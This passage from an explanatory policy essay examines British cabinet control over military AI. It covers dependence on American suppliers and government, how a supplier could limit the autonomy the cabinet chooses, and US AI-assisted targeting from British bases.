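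The committee could publish its criticism and ask for a debate, but it couldn't make the government accept anything. Outside critics have since made similar complaints. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) warns that secrecy, private contractors and weak safeguards threaten human control. In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI.

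### Could an American company or president overrule the cabinet?

Much of the technology will come from the United States. In September 2025 the ministry announced a partnership with the American software company Palantir on AI for planning and targeting, which it said could lead to work worth up to £750 million over five years. In November 2026 the head of the Royal Navy signed a deal for Northrop Grumman's Talon, a jet-powered autonomous aircraft still at the prototype stage. He hopes it will fly from a British carrier in 2027, according to Forces News' *Navy to get jet-powered autonomous wingman for carrier trials*.

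Cole and Wilkinson report worries in Westminster about a "kill switch" and about depending on an ally that some policymakers no longer trust. A supplier can cut off support without a secret switch by withholding updates or ending access to a model that runs on its own servers, and Washington can tell it to do so. In March 2025 the American government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images while pressing Kyiv to negotiate. President Trump's 2026 memorandum on military AI protects American forces, but not British ones, from being cut off by a supplier.

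The American government or a supplier may be able to limit what the cabinet gets, although neither is a principal of the British forces. Suppose the cabinet wants 70 on the scale, and an American supplier will withdraw its model from any force that goes above 50. If the ministry's best replacement works safely only up to 30, the cabinet will accept 50. If the replacement works safely up to 65, the cabinet can ignore the supplier and take 65.

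In the first case a foreign company has held the cabinet back by 20 points, more than a British opposition could probably manage. People who fear a reckless cabinet might welcome this, but British voters can't remove the company or the American president, and the limit could as easily stop something Britain needed to do. It would also give British officers a second authority to cite, which they have rarely had. An officer who disliked the cabinet's setting could say that the software doesn't allow it, and a minister without technical staff would have trouble telling whether that was true.

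The government is trying to improve its alternatives while staying close to Washington. In August 2026 it secured access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs to train British systems on battlefield data. Four weeks later it announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. Streeting called for still closer cooperation in a Washington speech that October (*UK Defence Secretary Wes Streeting Calls for Renewed US-UK Defence Innovation Partnership*, 2026). Britain also knows more about leading models than most foreign buyers do because the AI Security Institute tests them, but this can't guarantee their supply.

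American forces also operate from British soil, and the cabinet has even less control over them. Early in 2026 Prime Minister Keir Starmer refused to let the United States use British bases for its war with Iran, then on 1 March agreed to "defensive" action against missiles and drones. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) questions whether such a distinction can hold in a war. When the defence secretary was asked whether he would seek Parliament's approval before allowing such operations, a junior minister replied on his behalf that the government considers permissions case by case (Parallel Parliament, *Military Operations*, 2026).

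Cole and Wilkinson write that American forces have used AI to identify and select targets in that war. When an MP asked whether Britain had any role in choosing or verifying the targets that the Americans attacked from British bases, the ministry declined to comment on another country's operations (Parallel Parliament, *Iran*, 2026). The cabinet could have withdrawn its permission at any time, but MPs could not find out whether it was checking the targets.
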